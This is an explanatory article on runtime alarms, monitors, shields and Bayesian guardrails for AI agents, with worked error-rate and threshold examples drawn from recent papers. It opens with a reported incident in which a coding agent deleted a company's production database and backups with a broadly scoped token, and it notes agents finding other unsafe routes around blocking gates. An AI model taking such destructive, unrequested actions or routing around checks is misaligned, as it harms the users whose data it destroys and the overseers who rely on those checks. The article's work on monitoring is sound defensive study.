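# Runtime alarms for high-reward AI actions that break a safety constraint or cannot be checked against it

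## What the trigger checks and how its errors are counted

A runtime alarm checks an AI agent's actions as the agent proposes them and triggers a response when one looks unsafe, such as blocking it or asking a person. The actions that best serve the agent's task are often the hardest to judge, because the quickest way to finish can be a shortcut that breaks a safety rule, and nobody may have the information to tell whether a given shortcut does.

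On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a single call to the cloud provider Railway removed the data and its backups. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for tests, when it ran into a credential problem. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent tried to fix the problem with an access token that had far broader permissions than its purpose required, and that Railway asked for no confirmation. In a written answer to later questions, printed in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent said it had guessed that only the staging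 volume would be deleted. The call itself is enough to show the problem without this explanation, which, like other explanations after the fact, is weak evidence of what the model computed at the time.

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions to pursue an objective. Its objective reward is the score that its design or training pushes it to raise, which may differ from what its designers want. For a coding agent, this is roughly a score for finishing the task. A safety constraint is a condition that the agent's actions must satisfy no matter how much reward they bring. A monitor is a system that checks the actions against the constraints while the agent runs, and a trigger is the rule that determines when the monitor's judgement raises an alarm.

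### Three verdicts

A monitor can return three verdicts on an action: satisfied, violated or undetermined. It returns undetermined when it can show neither that the action keeps the constraint nor that it breaks it. The PocketOS deletion violates a rule against destructive actions that the user has not requested, since nobody had asked for a deletion. Under a rule against touching production data, a monitor that had only the call and the volume's identifier would have had to return undetermined. The verdict also depends on how the rule is worded. The instruction that Business Today quotes from the agent's reply forbade destructive git commands, which are commands to a version-control tool, so a monitor that applied it literally would have allowed a call to a cloud provider.

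The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define the three verdicts precisely. The monitor outputs "true" if the observations so far establish that the execution satisfies the property, "false" if they establish that it does not, and "?" otherwise. The verdict depends on the observations as well as the action, so two monitors with access to different observations can return different verdicts on the same action and both be correct.

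The trigger's design determines what happens after an "undetermined" result. The monitoring algorithm in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) pauses the agent, rolls it back or escalates when a property is violated. When the result is inconclusive, it only adds one to a counter and lets the agent continue. A trigger built this way would have stopped the PocketOS deletion under the rule about unrequested actions but allowed it under the rule about production data.

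Many monitors return a score instead of a verdict, and the trigger fires when the score reaches a threshold. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, illustrates why with an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can check exactly whether transfers to one recipient stay under a daily cap, or whether the assistant sends anything after the user has revoked its access. But whether an email contains personal information depends on its meaning, so the monitor needs a fallible judge, typically another language model.

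This family of checks has no settled name. Ray uses the terms guardrails and gates, and *CURA* (2026) uses "certified runtime alarms". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, classifies similar systems as runtime monitoring and enforcement. The subject also has no founding paper, and an account of it has to combine work from formal verification, statistics, robotics and the security testing of software agents.

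### Where reward enters

A trigger can weigh the agent's reward for an action against the risk, allowing more risk when the reward is higher. It can instead treat a high reward as a warning sign and become stricter, because an agent that searches hard for high scores finds rule-breaking actions more often than one that acts at random.

Reward can also help decide which actions deserve a costly check, without counting for or against the action itself. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses this decision for agents that act on stored information which may be false. The decision depends on the probability that the information is false, the reliability of the check, the loss from acting on false information, and the loss from holding back. Suppose the information has a 10% chance of being false, the check is right nine times in ten, and holding back carries a loss of 1. A reassuring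 result lowers the chance of falsehood to about 1.2%, and a warning raises it to 50%. If the loss from acting on false information is below 2, the agent should act even after a warning. If it is above 82, the agent should hold back even after reassurance. A single check can change the decision only when this loss is between 2 and 82, so it is not worth paying for outside that range.

The loss from holding back an action includes the reward it would have earned, and both limits of the range rise in proportion to that loss. If the loss doubles, the range runs from 4 to 164. A larger reward can therefore move an action into or out of the range where a check is worthwhile, depending on the harm at stake.

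Other systems save their longer checks for unclear actions. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, a guardrail for computer-use agents, which operate a screen much as a person does. A language model first judges in one sentence whether the proposed action is an obvious step in the user's task. Only actions that fail this test get a longer analysis, which looks for planted instructions on the screen and predicts the action's effects.

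### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A false alarm is an alarm on an action that breaks no constraint. A miss is a violation on which the monitor raises no alarm, or raises one too late. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) matches these to the type I and type II errors of statistical testing. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant actions that set off an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of violations that are missed. If the trigger fires on undetermined verdicts, some compliant actions become false alarms. If it does not, some violations become misses.

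A person who receives an alarm also wants to know how likely it is to be real. Precision measures this as the share of alarms that turn out to be violations. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all examined actions that are violations. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are violations, and its monitor catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other actions.

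| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Compliant actions | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| All actions | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Precision is 45 out of 244, or about 18%, so more than four alarms in five are false, even though the monitor flags only one compliant action in fifty. In general, precision equals bd / (bd + (1 − b)f), where b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

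Published precision figures mostly come from collections in which violations are common. Ning and colleagues' benchmark contains 2,264 labelled actions, 1,000 of them misaligned, because the researchers kept only those attacked runs in which the attack succeeded and planted errors in others. At that base rate of 44%, the monitor in the table would have a precision of 97%. DeAction did best with GPT-5.1 Thinking, catching 76.8% of the misaligned actions with a precision of 89.9%, which implies a false-alarm rate of nearly 7%. If its miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same where one action in 200 is a violation, about 5% of its alarms would be real.

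The effect is even stronger in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), where the detectors reached a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a pool in which 144 of 165 runs had failed. Flagging every run would have given a precision of 0.87. The paper concludes that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates, and that operators should set the threshold by how many alerts their team can handle.

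Timing also affects the error count. A monitor that waits for the action has more evidence than one that must predict it. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tested both kinds. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had to warn of violations before an agent acted, their precisions were 0.72 and 0.74. The paper's own method, which used the messages that agents had exchanged beforehand, reached 0.98. Monitors that saw the logged action came close to 1.00, but if the action is a deletion, an alarm from the log comes too late to prevent it and counts as a miss.

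Error rates also look much lower when counted per action than per task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* counts a false alarm whenever a safe sequence sets off the monitor at any step. If errors at different steps are independent, a 2% false-alarm rate per action means that about 87% of compliant tasks of 100 actions are interrupted at least once. Ray gives the matching formula for misses. With base rate q and miss rate β, the chance that at least one violation slips through over H steps is 1 − (1 − qβ)^H, or about 5% for the table's figures and 100 steps. Both numbers are rough guides because real errors cluster, since a monitor that misclassifies a situation once tends to do so again.

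Error rates can also change even when the threshold stays the same. The monitor in *CURA* used a threshold with a certified false-alarm rate of 10%, but the rate tripled when the researchers applied the unchanged monitor to runs planned by a frontier model. All the detection rates in that work come from an agent that was not optimising against the monitor.

### A threshold from costs

One way to choose the threshold starts from what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an action is a violation, F the cost of blocking a safe action, and M the net loss from a missed violation. Blocking costs (1 − p)F on average, and allowing the action costs pM. Blocking is cheaper when pM exceeds (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

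p > F / (F + M).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives this threshold for classifiers in general. With F = 1 and M = 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, so the trigger should block even an action that is 98% likely to be safe.

If a block also forfeits a reward of 20, F becomes 21 and the threshold rises to 21/121, about 17%. An action with a 10% chance of being a violation, which the trigger would have blocked before, now goes through. M stays at 100 because it is the harm minus whatever the violating action would have earned. If the harm were 100 and the agent collected its 20 even when it broke the rule, M would fall to 80 and the threshold would rise further, to about 21%. Elkan warned that people easily measure forgone benefits from one baseline and losses from another. That mistake is easy to make when a trigger takes its reward figures from the agent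 and its harm figures from a risk register.

A trigger that counts forgone reward as a loss therefore allows the most risk for the most rewarding actions. With M still at 100, a reward of 100 raises the threshold past 50%, and a reward of 900 raises it to 90%, even though the actions are no safer. An agent that maximises its reward will keep presenting the monitor with these high-reward actions. Where the objective reward differs from what the designers want, part of the forgone reward used to justify the risk has no value to anyone.

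The leniency arises because the harm stays fixed while the reward grows. In Elkan's example of credit-card fraud, larger payments get stricter treatment because the possible loss grows much faster than the gain. The bank earns 2% on a legitimate payment and loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one, while refusing a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and costs $20 if it was not. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%. A designer who wants to put reward into the formula needs to know which pattern the agent's actions follow. The loss from a deleted database has little to do with the value of the task that prompted the deletion.

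An overseer can also use the formula to decide whether to act on a monitor's alarms. Acting on all of them is better than ignoring them when the monitor's precision exceeds F/(F + M). The monitor in the table has a precision of 18%, well above the threshold of 1%. Its 45 catches prevent losses of 4,500, while its 199 false alarms cause losses of 199. If each false alarm also forfeits a reward of 20, the losses from false alarms rise to 4,179, and acting on the alarms is barely worthwhile. The highest false-alarm rate at which it is still worthwhile drops from about 45% to just over 2%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, found similar limits for simulated robots whose only response to an alarm was to stop and start again. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately was worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful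 runs.

### Penalties, hard constraints and escalation

The cost-based rule assigns each violation a penalty, M, which a large enough reward can outweigh. Under a hard constraint, the trigger blocks every action the monitor finds in violation, whatever the reward. Formal shields, which refuse actions that a model of the environment shows to be unsafe, work this way. A fixed limit on risk falls between these two approaches. The overseers decide how often they will tolerate a missed violation, and that limit determines the penalty. Ray shows that the best policy under such a limit acts as if each unit of risk carried a fixed penalty, and that when a block has no effect on later actions, the policy's blocking rule is the one derived above.

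A hard constraint is only as reliable as the monitor's verdicts. If the monitor can settle every case, as with a cap on transfers, the trigger can refuse all the forbidden actions and no others. If the monitor is a fallible judge, requiring it to miss nothing pushes the threshold towards zero and the trigger towards blocking everything. Ray ran 23 language-model judges on 132 instructions, 35 of them attacks, and calibrated each judge's threshold to limit its misses. At a limit of 5%, the procedure set every judge to block everything. This is partly because the sample was small. A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 known violations, even for a judge that misses none, and Ray calibrated on half of the 35 attacks. At a limit of 10%, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the violations and blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

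Blocking also changes what the agent does next, which the simple formula leaves out. Ray reran an agent through 949 episodes with a strict gate in place. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the gate stopped 78% of the agent's calls and task success fell from 25% to 18%. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, the gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. Dantas and colleagues report a worse result on customer-service tasks, where a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions but agents in most settings completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. They caution that this result rests on one study.

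Escalation passes a flagged action to a person or a stronger checker before the agent carries it out. The agent can still collect the reward of 20 if the reviewer approves, so the reward no longer counts as a loss, except for whatever the delay destroys. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent should escalate when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs 1 and an error 100, this threshold is 1%, however large the reward. Their model assumes that the reviewer's answer is correct, but a reviewer with no more information than the monitor cannot settle an undetermined verdict.

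The rule also needs accurate probabilities, and small errors matter at low thresholds. An agent that underestimates its chance of being wrong by two percentage points behaves as if the threshold were 3% instead of 1%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, on records of human decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its own accuracy. The accuracy at which a model escalated half of its decisions ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Training helped. A fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B chose the option with the lower expected loss in nearly every case when the prompt included a figure for the prediction's accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

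## Shields that block actions a model shows to be unsafe

A shield is a monitor that computes an action's consequences from a mathematical model of the environment, so it does not depend on a language model's estimate of its own accuracy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent will also try dangerous actions, and a penalty discourages them only after the damage is done. A shield blocks these actions before they take effect, both during and after training.

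### Computing a shield

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain the construction using a delivery drone that flies over a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. The designer first writes a model that lists the states (here, the drone's possible positions), the actions (north, east, south and west) and the states each action can lead to. Because of a southwest wind, flying north may take the drone to the cell to the north or the one to the northeast.

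The designer then states the safety constraint in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time. The constraint might require the drone to never collide with an obstacle, or to reach its target within 30 minutes. A standard procedure combines the constraint with the model and marks states that violate the constraint as unsafe.

An algorithm then finds the states from which the agent can still stay safe. It works backwards from the unsafe states, marking a state as dangerous if, whichever action the agent takes there, the environment can respond in a way that leads to an unsafe or dangerous state. In one cell next to a building, for example, the drone can fly north or east, but the wind may blow it into the building either way, so the algorithm marks that cell. It then marks the cells from which the drone cannot be sure of avoiding the marked ones, and repeats this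 until it finds no more. From any remaining state, the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.

When the agent proposes an action, the shield looks up the states that could follow and allows the action only if all of them are safe. It may therefore block an action that would make a violation unavoidable, even if the violation would occur many steps later. This worst-case check never returns an undetermined verdict, because it counts an action as unsafe if it could lead to any unsafe state, however unlikely.

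A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose, then replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. Könighofer and colleagues note that a post-shield is easier to add to an existing agent but can disrupt its learning. If the agent proposes flying a drone north and the shield sends it east, the training system should credit the resulting reward to the move east. Only a post-shield gives overseers an event that can serve as an alarm, because an agent behind a pre-shield never gets the chance to propose an unsafe action.

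### Relative and absolute limits on risk

In some environments every action has a small chance of ending in a violation, and a worst-case shield would block them all. A drone that shares the sky with erratic aircraft can never rule out a collision. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare the risks of the available actions. Their model gives each outcome a probability. A model checker, which is a program that analyses a model's possible futures, then computes p(a), the lowest achievable probability of a later violation after action a. This is the risk that remains if the agent takes a now and makes the safest possible choices from then on. If p* is the risk of the safest available action, the shield allows a when

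δ · p(a) ≤ p*.

An earlier version of the paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), defines δ as a value the designer sets between 0 and 1. The shield allows only the safest actions when δ is 1 and blocks nothing when δ is 0.

Suppose the safest action has a risk of 0.02 and another has a risk of 0.05. With δ = 0.5, the left-hand side for the second action is 0.025, which is more than 0.02, so the shield blocks it. With δ = 0.3, it is 0.015, so the shield allows the action. The shield allows any risk up to p*/δ, which is 0.04 in the first case and about 0.067 in the second.

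An absolute threshold compares p(a) with a fixed limit instead. The two rules can give opposite results:

| Risks of the two available actions | Relative rule, δ = 0.5 | Absolute limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.05 | Allows only the first | Allows both |
| 0.30 and 0.50 | Allows both | Allows neither |
| 0 and 0.01 | Allows only the first | Allows both |

When every action is risky, as in the second row, the relative rule always allows the safest action, so the agent can still act. But it also allows an action with a 50% risk because the safest one has a 30% risk. The absolute limit rules out both actions, so the designer has to provide a fallback. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a predefined manoeuvre, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available.

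The third row shows the relative rule at its strictest. If any action has no risk, p* is zero and the shield blocks every action that has some, for any δ above zero. This happened throughout the tests in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), where the agent could always avoid violations completely, so the relative shield behaved just like a worst-case one. Unlike an alarm from an absolute limit, an alarm from a relative limit does not show that the action is dangerous, only that a much safer one was available.

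Neither rule uses the agent's reward, so the designer can leave reward out of the model. For one maze in the arcade game Pac-Man, this reduced the model from about 10^50 states to about 10^12. However, Jansen and colleagues also describe an adjustment that brings reward back in. When the agent stops making progress on its objective, they lower δ so that the shield allows riskier actions, and they restore it once progress resumes. The adjustment therefore gives more freedom to a stuck agent, and the PocketOS agent was stuck on a credential problem when it deleted the database.

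### Risk that builds up over several steps

Both rules assume that after each action the agent will behave as safely as possible, which an agent that maximises reward has no reason to do. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent can take a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of a violation at each of four steps, and the limit for all four steps together is 10%. The shield allows the risky action at the first step because the agent could still choose the harmless action at the other three. It then allows the risky action at every later step for the same reason. An agent that takes it every time has a 1 − 0.9^4 chance of a violation, or about 34%.

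Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can solve this problem completely. Their proof uses an example that can be pictured as two rooms, each with a safe exit and an exit that leads to a violation. The agent is equally likely to enter either room, and the limit on risk is 50%. An agent that would take the bad exit in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to cause a violation. The shield observes the agent in just one room per run, so it cannot tell these agents apart. Blocking the bad exit in either room interferes with an agent that was within the limit, while allowing it in both lets the second agent exceed it. The same problem arises for any limit strictly between 0 and 1.

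A designer therefore has to choose which error to accept. An optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken compared with the safest choices, and intervenes when the total would exceed what the limit allows. A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent will otherwise behave as dangerously as possible, and allows risky choices only after enough safe ones. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the safest behaviour has a risk of 0.1, the most dangerous has a risk of 0.271, and the limit is 0.2. The agent's first choice adds 0.045 to the minimum risk. The optimistic shield allows it because the limit permits an increase of up to 0.1. The pessimistic shield blocks it because the choice reduces the worst-case risk by only 0.0405, and staying within the limit requires a reduction of 0.071.

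The pessimistic shield guarantees that the limit holds, but in the tests it blocked about as much as a worst-case shield. Heck and colleagues therefore also build shields from logs of the agent's past choices. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add logged choices one at a time, keeping each only if the worst case stays within the limit.

The tests used agents that maximised reward and ignored safety. In a power-management task, such an agent had a 47.9% chance of a violation. A baseline shield that limits how much riskier an action can be than the safest one allowed everything the agent did, even when the intended limit on overall risk was 1%. The shield built from logs kept the risk to 1% and still allowed 79% of the agent's actions. In a drone-delivery task with a 20% limit, the shield built from logs allowed 66% of actions, compared with 21% for the worst-case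 shield.

### Shields with incomplete information

The rules so far assume that the shield knows which state the environment is in. Often it has only partial observations, which fit several states. Carr and colleagues (2023) developed shields for this situation that allow an action only if it is safe in every state that fits the observations. The shield therefore blocks any action whose safety is in doubt because information is missing. Computing the best behaviour under partial observation is difficult and, in general, impossible. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the practical solution is to allow only some of the safe actions. Such shields still guarantee safety and can speed up learning.

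In the PocketOS case, the volume's identifier alone could belong to either a staging copy or production data, so this kind of shield blocks the deletion, even if the volume is 99.9% likely to be a staging copy. The shield allows a lookup of the volume's environment, because that is safe in both cases. If the lookup shows that the volume is in staging, the shield can then allow the deletion.

Such a shield blocks every action whose safety it cannot determine, so it raises more false alarms the less it can observe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes less strict shields, which use noisy sensor readings to make the agent's behaviour safer overall without rejecting individual actions outright. This lets the designer balance reward against safety.

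### Training with and without a shield

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports two experiments with a simulated delivery drone. In the first, the drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone. The researchers used a pre-shield with absolute guarantees and modeled the second drone as trying to cause a collision. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never violated the constraint. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but took several times as long to do so.

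In the second experiment, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and limited the risk of hitting a building to 0%, 3% or 5%. Lower limits led to fewer violations during training. The agents with 3% and 5% limits learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent and the one with the 0% limit. The unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, which had a relatively high risk of a crash. With a limit of 3% or 5%, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them, while the 0% limit forced a long detour.

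In both experiments the agent lost reward for colliding, so it already had a reason to avoid collisions. Some of the agents in Heck and colleagues' tests ignored safety, which made them a harder test for a shield. With those agents, the relative shields often either blocked nearly every action or made no difference.

Jansen and colleagues tested a shield in Pac-Man, where the agent collects dots while ghosts chase it. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the average score during training from −360 to 535 and the share of games won from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the share won rose only from 1% to 7%. A game ends only when the agent wins or is caught, so ghosts still caught the shielded agent in 16% of games in the small maze and 93% in the larger one. The researchers explain that the shield looked only ten steps ahead, too few to stop the ghosts from surrounding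 the agent.

### How far the model can be trusted

The most common objection to shields is that their guarantees are only as good as the model. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield cannot prevent a violation if the model leaves out something relevant to safety. For example, a shield can fail when a vision system misidentifies an obstacle, even if the shield's model is otherwise perfect.

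Jansen and colleagues modelled the Pac-Man ghosts by counting how often each ghost made each move in small practice mazes and converting the counts into probabilities. This can leave a gap in the model, because a move that never occurred in practice has a probability of zero and the shield treats it as impossible. A model of a cloud provider's system can have similar gaps. If it showed backups surviving the deletion of a volume, it would have classified the PocketOS call as recoverable.

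The model needs to include only what matters for safety. The drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the delivery address, which makes the model smaller and easier to check. A designer who doubts the probabilities can drop them and assume the worst at every step, but the shield will then block more actions. Even a worst-case model has to list everything the environment could do, so assuming the worst does not help with an outcome that nobody thought of.

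Jansen and colleagues limit how far ahead the shield checks, because small errors in the model add up over longer periods. Some researchers bound the risk when the true model is unknown, and others learn a model from the agent's logs. Heck and colleagues say their shields can provide provable safety with a learned model if its accuracy is formally guaranteed.

The model's size is another difficulty. Shields can handle models with billions of states, but Könighofer and colleagues expect that real applications may need far more. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, proposes a method intended to scale better than those that use linear programming, a standard optimisation technique.

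### When blocking causes harm

Another objection is that blocking an action can be dangerous. Refusing to delete a database usually leaves everything as it was, but if an agent is driving a car towards an obstacle and refuses to steer, the car will crash. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that most guardrails for generative AI overlook this because they refuse outputs they classify as unsafe without offering an alternative. They propose using a safety filter, a tool from control engineering that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

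Their system, ReGuard, combines a monitor with a recovery policy that supplies the replacement actions. Both depend on a margin ℓ, which measures how far the current state is from failure. For a car this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent it is the money left in the budget. ReGuard learns a safety score Q for each action, using the training target

Q = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s′) + γ · min{ℓ(s′), max Q′}.

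Here s′ is the next state, max Q′ is the score of the best action available there, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a later gain can make up for an earlier loss. ReGuard takes the minimum instead, so the score reflects how close the agent will come to failure even if it does its best to avoid failing. If Q is above zero, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise ReGuard replaces it with the highest-scoring action.

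One of the shopping tests shows why the monitor has to look ahead. The cart held seven items worth $469.89, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. The unprotected agent, which ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95, and could still have got the total down to $31.46. Removing a $14.47 item next lowered the total again, but the two cheapest items left in the cart then cost $50.99 together, so the agent could no longer meet the budget. It finished with a total of $118.98, while ReGuard finished with $40.94.

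ReGuard is a version of the small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that the researchers trained in simulation on the outcomes of its actions. In the shopping test, it met the budget from seven of eight starting carts. The same model without this training did so from five, and GPT-4o from seven. These results are too few to separate the systems clearly.

In the larger driving tests, ReGuard chose every steering action from a text description of the scene. The car reached its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed, by crashing or leaving the road, in 18.8%. A version with access to the exact positions failed in 13.2%. Without special training for the task, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed in 59.4% and GPT-4o in 68.2%.

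ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its driving. It wrongly flagged about 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible, but caught only 56% of those from which ReGuard's recovery policy could not save the car. These percentages assume that "positive" in the paper's figures means "safe", which fits the researchers' explanation that the monitor overestimates how well the recovery policy works.

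Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a monitor that could only refuse, modelled on the safety classifier LlamaGuard. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because a refusal ended the simulation before the crash. It did not help more cars reach their goal, and a real car would have kept moving. Adding a recovery policy to it made little difference, because the monitor had learned to detect whether the next action would cause a crash, and by then it was often too late to recover.

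In another test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by a language model, and stepped in when the driver's intended action looked unsafe. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, and ReGuard intervened at 62% of steps. When the driver followed only advice that seemed urgent, failures fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers had given ReGuard the correct manoeuvre in advance, so this test measured how well it persuaded the driver.

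Replacing refusal with recovery makes the system depend even more on a good model. ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are unsafe, and Pandya and colleagues say building one is still an open problem for many kinds of agent. They also trained each guardrail for one fixed constraint and have not yet shown that it can adapt to a new one after training.

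## A Bayesian guardrail tested where high reward causes the harm

A shield relies on one model of the environment, so its guarantee fails if that model is wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a monitor, called a guardrail, that holds many models, called theories, and weights each by the evidence. The guardrail rejects an action if a cautious theory that is still plausible gives the action too high a probability of harm. Most of the work is mathematical, but the researchers also tested the guardrail in a simulated game where the reward itself triggers the harm.

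### Many theories instead of one model

Each theory assigns probabilities to what the agent may observe and to harm, which either happens or does not. The monitor gives each theory a starting weight, called its prior. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The updated weight is the theory's posterior. The designer has to supply data that carry information about harm, a task Bengio and colleagues leave to later work, but does not have to write the safety constraint as a formula.

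The guardrail estimates an action's risk using the most pessimistic theory among those that remain credible. A weighted average of the theories' predictions can miss a danger, which the paper illustrates with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, the average hides the warning. Always following the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but it would let even a far-fetched theory block almost any action.

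Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a storage volume, and the monitor holds three theories about what the volume contains:

| Theory | Weight | Predicted harm | Weight × harm | Weight as a share of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data only | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 |
| Test data and some internal files | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33 |
| Production data | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.10 |

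The average risk is 0.006 + 0.006 + 0.060 = 0.072. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so a guardrail that uses this average would allow the deletion. If the volume holds production data, the true risk is six times the threshold.

### Two cautious bounds

Proposition 3.3 in the paper applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It uses the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm, written τ̃. If τ* is the true theory and a is the proposed action, then after enough observations

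P(harm | a, τ*) ≤ P(harm | a, τ̃).

The proof relies on the true theory eventually outweighing every other theory as independent data accumulate. If a different theory then has the largest product despite its lower weight, it must predict at least as much harm as the true one. In the table, the production theory has the largest product, so the guardrail estimates the risk at 0.60 and rejects the deletion.

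The proposition does not specify how many observations are enough, and the bound can fail before that point. Suppose the true theory predicts harm with probability 0.9 but has a weight of only 0.01, while a rival with a weight of 0.99 predicts harm with probability 0.02. The rival has the larger product of weight and predicted harm, 0.0198 against 0.009, so the guardrail estimates the risk at 0.02. The assumption of independent draws also fails for an agent, because its observations depend on its own choices, which change as it learns.

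Proposition 4.5 does not need that assumption. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps a set of credible ones. A theory is credible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories, where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. The last column of the table gives each theory's share of that combined weight, to compare with α. At α = 0.05, all three theories are credible, the highest prediction is 0.60, and the guardrail rejects the deletion. At α = 0.2, the production theory drops out, the highest remaining prediction is 0.02, and the guardrail admits the deletion. That prediction is well below the average of 0.072, so a large α can make the rule less cautious than averaging.

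The shields for partial observation in the previous section block the deletion of a volume even if it is 99.9% likely to be a test copy. The Bayesian guardrail blocks it only if α is at most 0.001, because with a larger α the theory that the volume is in production no longer counts as credible.

To state the guarantee, let δ be the chance of failure that the designer will accept, and let P(τ*) be the prior weight of the true theory. If α < δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

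P(harm | a, τ*) ≤ the highest P(harm | a, τ) among the credible theories τ.

If the three theories in the example started with equal weights, the guarantee would hold with a probability of just under 85% at α = 0.05 and just under 40% at α = 0.2. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that covers all theories, credible or not. It divides the largest product of weight and harm by δ · P(τ*). The result can exceed 1, which makes it useless as a limit on a probability. In the example, it is 1.2 when δ = 0.15.

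The guardrail admits an action only if its risk is at or below the threshold under every credible theory. So when the bound holds, the guardrail never admits an action whose true risk is above the threshold, however long the run. An action it admits can still cause harm, for example one with a 5% risk. The bound also doesn't limit how many safe actions the guardrail rejects, whereas some robot monitors limit false alarms over a whole run.

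### Why the true theory stays credible

The guarantee depends on the true theory staying in the credible set. Misleading data can lower the theory's weight, but the proof uses the reciprocal of that weight to show that a large drop is unlikely.

For example, the true theory could be that a coin is fair, and a rival theory that it lands heads 90% of the time. Both start with a weight of 0.5, so the reciprocal of the true theory's weight starts at 2. Heads lowers that weight to 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36, which makes the reciprocal 2.8. Tails raises it to 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83, which makes the reciprocal 1.2. Since the coin is fair, the two outcomes are equally likely, and the reciprocal averages 2, its starting value.

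The same holds for any set of theories. The reciprocal may rise or fall at each step, but it never rises on average, so it is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, caps the chance that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches k times its starting value at 1/k. Bengio and colleagues compare the supermartingale to a share price that never rises on average. If such a share had more than a 10% chance of multiplying tenfold, an investor could make money on average by buying it and selling when it did.

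For the coin, the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls to 0.05 is therefore at most 10%, even over an endless series of tosses. In general, the probability that the weight ever falls below δ · P(τ*) is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ · P(τ*), the weight always stays above α with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A weight above α is enough to keep the theory credible because the combined weight of the theories never exceeds 1.

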